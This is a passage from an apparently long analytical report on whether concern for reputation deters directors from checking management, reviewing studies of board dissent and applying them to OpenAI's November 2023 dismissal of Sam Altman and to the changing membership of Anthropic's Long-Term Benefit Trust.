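Both studies found that opposing management puts a director's current seat at risk. Their findings differ on the director's prospects at other companies, probably because they compare dissenters with different people. Du and colleagues compared dissenters with directors at all kinds of companies. The companies that drew objections were losing money on average, and a director of a failing company may lose standing whether or not they objected. Jiang and colleagues compared dissenters with silent colleagues on the same board, who would have shared any disgrace.

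That is closer to the choice a director faces, since a director who is voting is already on the board and can only choose whether to object, so I find the evidence of a small reward more convincing. But some of the reward may really be a penalty on the silent colleagues, whose reputations suffered when the trouble became public. If the public never learns what a board overlooked, as could happen with a failed safety test, its members' reputations won't suffer for their silence.

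### Waiting until it is safe

If directors expect to suffer for dissenting, we would expect them to dissent most when they have the least left to lose. In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Ma and Khanna (2013) studied when Chinese directors dissented. They defined the "endgame" as the 60 days before either the board's chair or the director left. These periods made up 4% of the average director's tenure but contained 27% of all dissent, so dissent was about nine times as frequent in the endgame as at other times.

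Dissent was also more likely once the chair who had appointed the director was gone. The published version, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), attributes both patterns to reciprocity, in which directors feel indebted to the person who gave them the seat and support that person until the relationship ends. This report calls that motive gratitude. Fear of the chair would produce the same timing, and so would a quarrel that led first to a dissenting vote and then to a resignation.

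Reputational dependence explains the timing less well. Companies publish dissenting votes, so leaving one board doesn't hide a director's vote from the chairs of other boards. A director who feared the whole business community would have nearly as much to lose in the last month on a board as in the first. Most of the pressure seems to have come from people the director would have to keep facing on that board. The difference between first and second terms also suggests this, because a second-term director has less to gain from pleasing current management but still needs a good name elsewhere.

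Ma and Khanna nevertheless found that dissenters were more likely to leave the market for directorships altogether, which they estimated as a loss of more than 10% of annual income. Some may have been about to retire and so felt free to speak. Jiang and colleagues checked for something similar among dissenters with several seats, and found that they left their other boards at about the same rate as the other directors there. That suggests these dissenters were not on their way out of the profession, but also that their other boards did not rush to remove them.

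Ma and Khanna found that even directors who dissented usually gave mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticized management openly. In a summary of the work for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Khanna and Ma (2013) described a dilemma in which directors need both a public reputation for active monitoring and a "private" reputation for being friendly with those in control.

### Well-connected directors

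On a simple view of reputational dependence, directors who are more embedded in a professional network should dissent less. *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards* (Zhang, Liu and Zhong, 2024) tested something close to this. It mapped the network of Chinese directors from 2006 to 2013, linking any two people who sat on the same board, and measured how central each director was, for example by counting direct links or how often a director lay on the shortest path between two others.

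Central directors dissented less often overall. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was because such directors can choose well-run companies, where there is less to object to. When they compared directors voting on the same proposal, as Jiang and colleagues had done, central directors dissented more. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because well-connected directors can check management's account against what happens at other companies, and because more people will hear if these directors neglect their duties.

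The result is weaker for independent directors, who matter most here. Their predicted chance of dissent barely changed between the least and most central directors, while that of other directors, such as executives and representatives of shareholders, rose from 8% to 20%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that independent directors depend on powerful insiders for their next board seat, and that this cancels out any wish to look vigilant.

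A central position in the network made independent directors neither bolder nor silent. This is only modest evidence against the simple prediction, because centrality differs from reputational concentration. A director can be central by sitting on boards in several unrelated industries, whose members have no shared opinion of any chief executive. A trustee who knows everyone in AI safety may be very central in that field and have no standing anywhere else.

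Dissent depended more clearly on who had appointed the director. Directors appointed by the current chair had about 22% lower odds of dissenting than colleagues voting on the same proposal.

### Leaving instead of objecting

A director who cares about their reputation can also protect it by resigning. China's new Securities Law, which took effect in 2020, greatly increased the fines for directors who fail to detect false financial reports. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* reports that directors then resigned more often, particularly those at companies with a higher risk of misreporting and those more concerned about their reputations. Dissent over financial reports often came shortly before a resignation.

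These resignations may be useful warnings to investors, but they remove the most worried directors from the companies that need them most. The effect could be worse at Anthropic, where the trust's directors have a majority of only one. Making directors more anxious about their reputations doesn't guarantee that they will stay and challenge the company's leaders.

American companies disclose when directors leave over disagreements but not how directors vote, so studies of boardroom disputes there, such as Agrawal and Chen's, tend to start from disputes serious enough to end in a departure. Other researchers use events that affect an entire board.

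- Farrell and Whidbee studied outside directors after a chief executive was forced out. Jiang and colleagues cite their work as evidence that directors benefit from dismissing an underperformer.
- Fos and Tsoutsoura studied proxy contests, in which a dissatisfied shareholder nominates rival candidates for the board. Directors who faced one went on to lose seats, including at other companies.
- Masulis and Mobbs found that directors with several seats put more effort into the more prestigious ones.

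Hinks reported research in 2025 in which directors who forced out underperforming chief executives lost standing, which conflicts with the more optimistic reading of Farrell and Whidbee. It is hard to settle this disagreement by studying dismissals, because a dismissal also signals that the company was in trouble and that the board may have chosen the wrong chief executive.

Shareholders impose the penalty in proxy contests, so it doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation's directors or Anthropic's trustees. Masulis and Mobbs's finding about prestigious directorships probably does apply. Few directorships are more prestigious than one at a leading AI lab, so the people who hold them have reason both to work hard and to avoid risking their seats.

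### When peers do the punishing

In most of the studies so far, the person a director opposed could also punish the director by declining to renominate them. Reputational dependence concerns third parties, and *Keeping Directors In Line* (Westphal and Khanna, 2003) provides the most direct evidence about them.

One study surveyed directors and chief executives at companies in the Forbes 500, a list of the largest American businesses. It combined their answers with public records showing which directors had sat on boards that adopted any of four changes that reduced managers' freedom, such as separating the jobs of chief executive and board chair. It then examined how those directors were treated on their other boards, where the changes had not directly affected anyone.

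Westphal and Khanna looked for what they called social distancing, meaning informal snubs such as leaving a director out of conversations between meetings, not asking for their opinion or ignoring what they said. These snubs don't remove a director from the board or appear in company filings, but they make the job less pleasant and the director less influential.

They report three main findings.

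1. Directors who had taken part in the changes experienced more social distancing on their other boards.
2. The effect was strongest for directors of low or middling status in the corporate elite. High status gave some protection.
3. Directors who had recently experienced social distancing were less likely to take part in such changes afterwards. This was also true of directors who had experienced it only indirectly.

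The last finding matters most because it suggests that a community can deter directors it has never punished, as long as they see what happened to someone else. It also covers nearly every step of the argument about reputational dependence, from the community's reaction to the director's later behaviour.

These findings warrant caution. Snubs are a matter of perception, and an abrasive director might both push for tougher governance and annoy people on every board. Directors whom colleagues ignore may also have fewer chances to change anything, which would look the same as being deterred. The community studied consisted largely of senior executives, who shared an interest in keeping boards weak. AI safety researchers do not share that interest, although they may want to protect a particular chief executive.

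The community Westphal and Khanna studied has also changed. Chu and Davis (2016) found that the well-connected "inner circle" of American directors disappeared in the 2000s, as boards stopped favouring people who already held many seats. They argue that this undermines several classic findings about the corporate elite. Snubs hurt less when directors on different boards don't know each other. AI labs, their funders and their overseers form a much smaller community, so it may resemble the old inner circle more than today's large-company boards do, though nobody seems to have measured this.

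A community's attitude to discipline can also reverse. Westphal and Zajac argued in *Defections from the Inner Circle* that chief executives who sit on other companies' boards usually protect those companies' chief executives, but may start to favour tighter control after their own boards impose it on them. If so, a few successful reforms could change what the whole group expects, as a few bold directors can in Levit and Malenko's model.

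Esteem among colleagues probably also affects a director's future posts. Westphal and Stern followed directors for two years to see whether flattery and similar behaviour helped them gain seats on boards where a fellow director was chief executive or sat on the nominating committee. The publisher Emerald also notes in a summary that women and members of ethnic minorities were substantially less likely to get such a seat. This shows how much discretion existing directors have over who joins them, and that discretion makes informal punishment possible.

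### Objections that leave no trace

Recorded dissent is a poor guide to how much pressure directors are under. In a made-up example, two boards each consider 1,000 proposals, and the directors on each privately object to 50.

| | Board that management takes seriously | Board that is afraid of management |
|---|---|---|
| Management drops or changes the proposal before the vote | 40 | 4 |
| Directors swallow their doubts and vote yes | 4 | 40 |
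| Directors vote no | 6 | 6 |

An outsider would see directors dissent on 0.6% of proposals at both companies, although one board does its job well and the other barely does it.

There is some evidence that boards avoid or settle disagreements before a vote. In Jiang and colleagues' data, first-term directors dissented less than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal, but the difference disappeared in comparisons between companies. They suggest that managers avoid putting bad proposals to directors who are ready to object. Chinese companies must also send out papers before a meeting, which gives both sides time to settle. Khanna and Ma expected mandatory disclosure to make boards try harder to resolve disagreements first, so they thought China's figures were a lower bound on how much directors disagree.

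Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which making the boardroom more transparent strengthened people's existing tendencies to be vigilant or passive. This fits Levit and Malenko's warning about publishing votes.

The career results have a similar bias. Researchers can only observe the effects of dissent on directors who chose to dissent, and directors who expected it to ruin them presumably kept quiet. Suppose ten directors consider objecting. Two would lose nothing and the other eight would lose half their income. If only those two object, the data will show no penalty for dissent. The modest penalties and rewards in the Chinese studies are therefore compatible with severe penalties that the silent directors would have faced if they had dissented.

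Nearly all of these researchers also measured punishment narrowly, by counting board seats, because these are easy to count. A lab board member who angers their community might keep every formal post but lose a grant, a collaborator or some friends.

Finally, most recorded dissent is mild compared with dismissing a chief executive. The Chinese votes were mainly about investments, related-party transactions, accounts and appointments. Despite the dissent, 92% of the proposals passed, and the people the dissenters opposed stayed in charge.

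### Whether directors see it coming

The claim that directors anticipate punishment holds up fairly well. Chinese directors dissent more when they can't be reappointed, when the person who chose them has left, and when they are about to leave themselves. Directors with more secure seats also dissent more. In the United States, Westphal and Khanna found that directors held back after seeing others snubbed.

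The evidence that directors anticipate a community's anger is much thinner. Most of the Chinese results concern the chair or controlling shareholder, who can remove a director from one particular board. Only Westphal and Khanna observed punishment by people with no direct stake in the dispute, and they studied a group that has since dispersed. Having a reputation to protect seems to have made directors bolder where outsiders, such as regulators and other companies' shareholders, approved of dissent.

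Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so a chief executive can't refuse to renominate them, which is the threat Chinese directors seem to have worried about most. The reactions of colleagues, funders and friends, which researchers have measured least, therefore make up a larger share of what these overseers have to fear.

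## The OpenAI board of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. The board belonged to the nonprofit that then controlled the whole organisation, and it had six members, so four votes were enough to dismiss him. No other leading AI lab's board has dismissed its chief executive, so this case is the closest to a direct test of whether directors hold back from checking leadership to protect their reputations.

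Much of the evidence is now sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found and whose board he left in 2018. Musk alleged that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

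The testimony comes from a lawsuit in which Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest and OpenAI's lawyers wanted the old board to look incompetent. The most important witness, the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, still held OpenAI shares and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

### Nine directors become six

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left by the summer: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Will Hurd, a former congressman; and Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Musk's companies. The trial exhibits collected on Hugging Face include a February text in which Zilis told a friend she had to resign. Altman had called that day to tell her so because Musk, the father of her children, was starting a rival AI effort. Zilis sent Altman a sympathetic message on the day the board dismissed him, so he may have lost a friendly vote by telling her to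 resign.

The board shrank from nine members in January to six by the autumn, which reduced the majority needed from five votes to four. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were unlikely to vote for Altman's removal. The other four directors were Sutskever and three people who didn't work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. By the autumn these four could remove Altman if they all agreed, whereas in January they would have needed a fifth vote.

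Sutskever had been considering Altman's dismissal for at least a year. In his October 2025 testimony, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". He objected to the word "planning", because removal had not been feasible before the departures. An outside observer in 2022 would have seen no sign of dissent on the board, although at least one director was already considering dismissal and lacked only the votes.

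The board nearly lost its chance to act against Altman in October. Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, had published a policy paper that Sutskever remembered as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Altman confronted her about it, according to a *New York Times* account summarised in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board.

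The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), pointed out that without Toner, Altman would have had a temporary majority, which he could have used to fill the empty seats with people who agreed with him. That assumes Sutskever would have sided with Altman and Brockman against D'Angelo and McCauley. If he had sided with the other two, they could have dismissed Altman by three votes to two. The outcome therefore depended on Sutskever, who had been willing to see Toner go but joined her against Altman within weeks.

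Toner testified that the effort to remove Altman began partly with Sutskever confiding his concerns (Fortune, 2026). The three outside directors then asked Sutskever for evidence, a request he thought most likely came from D'Angelo. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another, and a similar memo about Brockman. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

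### The five days

- Friday 17 November. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Murati interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he left the company. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning.
- Saturday 18 November. Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new company to house Altman and his colleagues, according to California Insider. That day or the next, the board spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about merging the two labs under Anthropic's leadership.
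- Sunday 19 November. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, and Toner told staff on the company's messaging system.
- Monday 20 November. Altman and Brockman were going to Microsoft (Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, described the weekend). Sutskever announced that he deeply regretted his part and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported. Most of the staff made the same threat in a letter.
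- Tuesday 21 November. The board agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo kept his, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Sutskever testified about a proposed merger with Anthropic. He didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He was very unhappy about the idea, but recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that none of the others opposed it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he couldn't describe.

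### A breakdown in trust

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings the following March. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because of a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

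The finding deserves some weight, because WilmerHale saw far more than any outsider has. But OpenAI released only a summary, and the directors on the special committee that received the review had joined under the settlement that brought Altman back. Rejecting him would have meant undoing the deal that gave them their seats. The jury in 2026 saw texts in which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed new directors (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Sutskever, though, knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

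Concerns about trust and safety are also hard to separate, since part-time directors rely on management to tell them about safety. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that these doubts came as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). When the review ended, she and Toner said in a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

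One accusation in the memo directly concerned safety. It alleged that Altman had misreported a colleague's view on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee with Microsoft. Under questioning, Sutskever said he had heard this only from Murati and didn't know whether the model had gone through the committee. The directors thus knew of a possible safety failure but never established the facts. They dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, which is much harder to explain to outsiders than a skipped safety review.

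### Whose opinion each director depended on

Toner's reputation was mostly in AI policy and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have funded much of the research on catastrophic risk from AI. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon reproduced, also lists her as an adviser to the Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI's lawyer took Sutskever through a chain of connections from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to its former leader Holden Karnofsky, and to his wife, Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president.

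Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, so many of the people whose esteem mattered to Toner had little reason to admire Altman. In the terms used earlier, her concentration was fairly high and her community's score for dismissing him was probably positive. After losing her board seat, she stayed at her Georgetown research centre and was its interim leader by 2025.

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur on the board since 2018, had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations. She had also worked in the Californian technology business, so her reputation probably depended on a wider range of people than Toner's did. Since leaving the board, she has mostly spoken about the episode jointly with Toner or under oath.

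Sutskever's standing rested on the esteem of AI researchers, especially those he worked with every day. He also had about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at stake when the board dismissed Altman, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath 2026), and a photograph among the trial exhibits shows him and Brockman with their arms around each other's shoulders. He voted against both Altman and Brockman anyway, reversed within three days, and then voted to reinstate Altman. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence. His OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026 (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

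D'Angelo is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim. He runs Quora, a question-and-answer site he co-founded, and was previously Facebook's chief technology officer. His peers were Silicon Valley founders and investors, and Altman, who had led the start-up investor Y Combinator, was about as well connected among them as anyone. D'Angelo still voted to remove him and, if Sutskever's memory is right, may have been the one who asked for the evidence. Quora also sold access to OpenAI's chatbots, among others, through its Poe app, so D'Angelo's commercial interests could have pushed him either way.

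Adam D'Angelo kept his job at Quora and his seat at OpenAI. He was still a director in February 2025, when Elon Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, addressed an offer for OpenAI's assets to the board (Toberoff, 2025). D'Angelo has said little publicly about his vote to remove Sam Altman, so it is hard to tell whether his peers forgave him, never minded, or needed one member of the old board to stay.

### What can be learned from four votes

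D'Angelo's vote rules out the simplest version of the claim, that directors from a chief executive's own world never act against him. Toner's and McCauley's votes fit the more careful version, that what matters is the community's opinion of the chief executive. But both also said they had good reasons to distrust Altman. If they were right, they would have voted the same way whatever their friends thought.

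The votes are weaker evidence than they seem about whether dependence makes directors timid, because a dismissal needed all four. Suppose four directors have seen the same evidence and each independently has an 80% chance of voting for dismissal. All four would do so about 41% of the time. If two of them depend on people who admire the chief executive, and this halves their chance to 40%, all four would vote for dismissal about 10% of the time. Dependence would have made dismissal a quarter as likely, yet both dependent directors would have voted for every dismissal that happened. OpenAI's board became famous because it acted, and if one nervous director had held out, there would have been no dismissal to study.

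The directors' actions after the vote are better evidence, since the case could have become famous without any of them reversing. The only director who reversed was the one whose colleagues were in revolt, as reputational dependence would predict. But he was also the only employee among the four and held billions of dollars in shares, though he testified that he hadn't been worried about losing them. He had come to believe that the company was about to collapse, which he thought would clearly be bad for its mission, and he disliked the idea of a merger with Anthropic. Any of these reasons could have led him to reverse without fear for his standing, and nobody can separate their effects in one person over one weekend.

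Ilya Sutskever's testimony suggests that directors may not foresee a community's anger. He said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", and WilmerHale likewise found that the board had not expected its decision to destabilise the company. Sutskever had more to fear from OpenAI's researchers than any other director, but was apparently undeterred because he misjudged people he had worked with for eight years. Reputational dependence can't restrain directors who don't anticipate the reaction, though it can still make them back down afterwards.

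Directors who consider dismissing a popular lab chief executive will now expect a revolt, so fear for their own standing is probably a stronger deterrent today than it was in 2023. But none of the four directors who removed Sam Altman seems to have suffered lasting professional harm, even though their attempt failed. All four had strong careers outside the boardroom, however, and a younger researcher on a short contract might not have recovered so easily.

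### Why the dismissal did not hold

The four directors were willing to dismiss the chief executive, and they had the votes and the legal power to do it. But the dismissal could not last without the support of the staff, the partner supplying the computing power, and whoever agreed to take the chief executive's place, because the company needed them to keep running. Within days the board had lost the support of all of them.

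The board gave staff little explanation for Altman's dismissal. The announcement named no incident, and the board published none of a 52-page memo it had. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told employees in a memo obtained by Axios that the cause was not "malfeasance" or anything to do with finances or safety, but a "breakdown in communications" (Axios report quoted in Tsai, 2023). To employees who might have accepted a dismissal over a hidden safety failure, this one looked like a quarrel. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

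More than 90% of employees demanded Altman's return and the board's resignation, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Murati was among them, although she had supplied most of the evidence against him and was the person best placed to tell staff why the board had acted. In recorded testimony played in 2026, she described Altman as "creating chaos" and as sometimes deceptive (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Staff also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

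Quitting in protest normally means giving up one's shares and looking for work, so most such threats are partly bluff. Microsoft made the OpenAI employees' threat believable. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. A sum that large would presumably have replaced much of what employees stood to lose. An individual engineer then risked very little by signing the letter, while refusing meant standing out in a company where nearly everyone had signed.

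Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft pushed. McCauley testified that Nadella seemed to want the old leadership back, while Nadella denied demanding it (People Matters). Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft were pressing for Altman's return. Microsoft's job offer would have put pressure on the board even if Nadella had never expressed a preference. He told the jury that he "wanted to hang on to the band" and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

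By the end, the directors' own goals also gave them a reason to reverse their decision. If the staff left for Microsoft, which already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, Altman would go on building the same systems with the same people, and no nonprofit would oversee him. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would betray its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a charter that puts humanity ahead of the company, but it could hardly have reassured people whose jobs and savings were at stake, and destroying the company would have achieved little if the work simply moved to Microsoft.

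### Too narrow, badly prepared or outmatched

One explanation is that the board was too narrow a group to be believed. After Sutskever changed sides, none of the remaining directors had a following among the staff, and none represented the investors. Two had ties to a movement that also had ties to a competitor's founders and funders, and within two days of the dismissal the board discussed handing OpenAI to that competitor. This very likely helped the story of a coup spread.

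The board was more varied than that account implies. The four directors who voted for dismissal were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, a Silicon Valley founder, Adam D'Angelo, and two people from AI policy, which is a fairly broad group for a board of six. Yet hardly anyone seems to have treated D'Angelo's vote as independent confirmation that the dismissal was justified. In an email to colleagues on the Sunday after the dismissal, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, traced the affair to Sutskever being "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails (2026)). According to *Why Sam Altman was fired*, the rest of the email focuses on disputes over computing power, bruised egos and a board that was out of its depth. The directors' varied backgrounds couldn't help them while they kept their reasons to themselves.

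The evidence that the directors prepared badly is much stronger. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. His memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, but he knew of no one who had done so. It "didn't occur" to him to check Murati's second-hand stories with the people involved. WilmerHale found that the board acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning key partners and without hearing Altman's side. Nadella, who couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors, called the episode "amateur city". Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, was soon calling for Altman's return.

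The directors had reason for some of their haste. They feared that Altman would win over their colleagues if he found out, and every interview risked a leak. One departure or one new director could also have ended their majority. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, directors stay silent in case the chief executive learns who spoke against him, which describes this situation quite well. Secrecy helped the four directors pass the vote, but it left them without the verified facts and informed allies they needed afterwards.

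It is also possible that no board could have won. Altman had hired many of the staff and raised most of the money, and Microsoft could offer to hire everyone. A thorough investigation would not have changed this, but it might have reduced the number of people who signed the letter. Staff who saw nearly everyone sign had reason to join in regardless of their private views, so the 90% figure overstates how committed they were. Some might have waited for the result if Murati had explained publicly what was in the screenshots, or if the board had suspended Altman while outside lawyers checked the memo.

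Poor preparation is the most likely reason the dismissal collapsed in four days, and people who were in the room support that explanation. It is much less certain that a well-prepared board would have succeeded. Such a board could plausibly have made a suspension hold, or won lasting concessions from Altman in return for keeping him. But if it had tried to dismiss him permanently, it would still have faced staff with the same shares at stake and the same offer from Microsoft. The board's narrowness mattered least while four people with different backgrounds were reaching agreement, and it mattered most after the vote, when they needed others to take their word that the dismissal was justified.

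The failed attempt also changed who oversaw Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The new board set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, and its members had much more experience of running large organisations, which the old board had badly needed. But Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and nearly all the other directors had arrived after his return as chief executive.

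## Which communities the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on now

Both labs have replaced most of their overseers since 2023. Public biographies show where the current overseers get their posts and esteem, which gives a fair idea of the weights in the measure used earlier. The scores, which represent how each community would judge an overseer for disciplining the chief executive, are mostly guesswork. The best guide to them is how much a community admires the lab or needs something from it.

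### How Anthropic's trust changed

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced five trustees with expertise in fields including AI safety and national security. Of the five, only Neil Buddy Shah is still a trustee.

| Trustee | In office | Where their standing mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | RAND, a policy research organisation; national security |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | AI safety research |
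| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Evidence Action, a global health charity |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Effective altruism organisations |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Since 2023 | Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity |
| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Law, foreign policy, Stanford University |
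| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Economics, the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Physics, Harvard University |

Most of the original trustees had standing in or near the effective altruism movement. Robinson worked for its organisations, and Christiano's field relied heavily on the movement's donors. Shah had been a senior manager at GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the movement. Anthropic's leaders had friends and relatives in the same circles, so if the trustees had dismissed Dario Amodei in 2023, they would have had to explain themselves to people who knew him and thought of Anthropic as the responsible lab. I suspect the score was negative for most of them.

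The statements Bahl and Robinson made when they left fit that guess. Anthropic (2026) quoted both of them praising its leadership, and Robinson, by then chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that he continued to admire the leaders' commitment to safety. People are usually polite in a company's press release, so the statements are poor evidence of how the two behaved in office, but they are somewhat better evidence about their community. If a movement's best-known organiser publicly admires a company's leaders, many people in the movement would probably not applaud the leaders' removal.

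The current trustees have much less to do with that world. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with the fifth seat empty. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 2022. Few economists would think better or worse of him for how he voted on Anthropic's chief executive, and he hardly needs another post. His dependence is therefore low and his score close to zero, so he can decide on his own judgement. He may still be reluctant to dissent, since prominent directors in the Chinese voting records dissented less as they got older.

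Stubbs is a professor at Harvard and was its dean of science until 2024. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence. His one link to Anthropic's business is through Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he was senior adviser on AI to the university's largest faculty and helped its members get access to models including Claude. He gave up that role less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment, but still sits on the faculty's AI committee. This is a weak tie, and his fellow physicists have no obvious reason to care who runs Anthropic.

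Fontaine's case is harder to assess. His think tank relies on donors and on access to officials in Washington, who have strong and conflicting opinions about Anthropic. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was dealing with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls. Some people in national security might welcome Amodei's dismissal because they resent his stand against the Pentagon, and others might resent the dismissal because they support that stand. A trustee in this position could feel pressure to discipline a chief executive for something unrelated to safety.

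The four trustees depend on communities with few members in common, so they are unlikely all to fear the same people. That is an improvement on 2023 if the worry is a shared reluctance to upset Amodei's admirers. But in the process the trust lost its two AI safety experts, Matheny and Christiano, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out in 2024 that they had not been replaced. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic still described the trust as having expertise in AI safety, although none of its four trustees at the time had made a career in it.

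#### The founders as donors

The trustees' communities may not stay so detached from Anthropic. Kahn reported that the company's new Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the trust, will donate to philanthropic organisations and may help people whom AI has harmed. At the offer price, the fund's shares are worth about $70 billion, and the shares the founders have pledged to give away about $112 billion.

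If both sums held their value and their owners gave away 5% a year, the donations would total about $9 billion annually, roughly what the Gates Foundation planned to spend in 2026. Shah runs a global health charity, Stubbs works at a university and Fontaine runs a think tank, and all three kinds of institution could reasonably hope for some of that money.

This is close to the earlier thought experiment about a chief executive who pays for half of a field. The gifts could matter even if none of these trustees wanted a grant, because their colleagues might want one and might be unhappy with a trustee who had humiliated the donors. The strength of the effect will depend on how much control the founders keep over the gifts, and on whether recipients can count on the money whatever happens at the company.

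### A trustee who joined the company

Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. At the time he led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, and he planned to return to Stanford that summer to run two academic programmes. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

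Outsiders don't know when the trustee who took a job at Anthropic first discussed it with the company, and the prospect may not have affected anything he did as a trustee. The precedent matters more than his motives, because future trustees have seen that one of them can move straight into a senior post at the company. The chief executive now visibly controls some of the posts a trustee might want next. In the simplified model of career incentives, that lowers the share of posts controlled by people who welcome discipline. The effect is probably small for someone like Bernanke and larger for a trustee in mid-career. Anthropic bars trustees from owning its shares, but it evidently lets them leave for a job at the company that presumably includes shares.

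The company also has some say in who becomes a trustee. Zinner found that the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits, before appointing anyone. The announcements about Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs each included an approving quotation from her. Such quotations are an ordinary courtesy and don't show that she chose the three trustees, but they make it unlikely that the trustees have appointed anyone she strongly objected to.

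### The directors the trust chose

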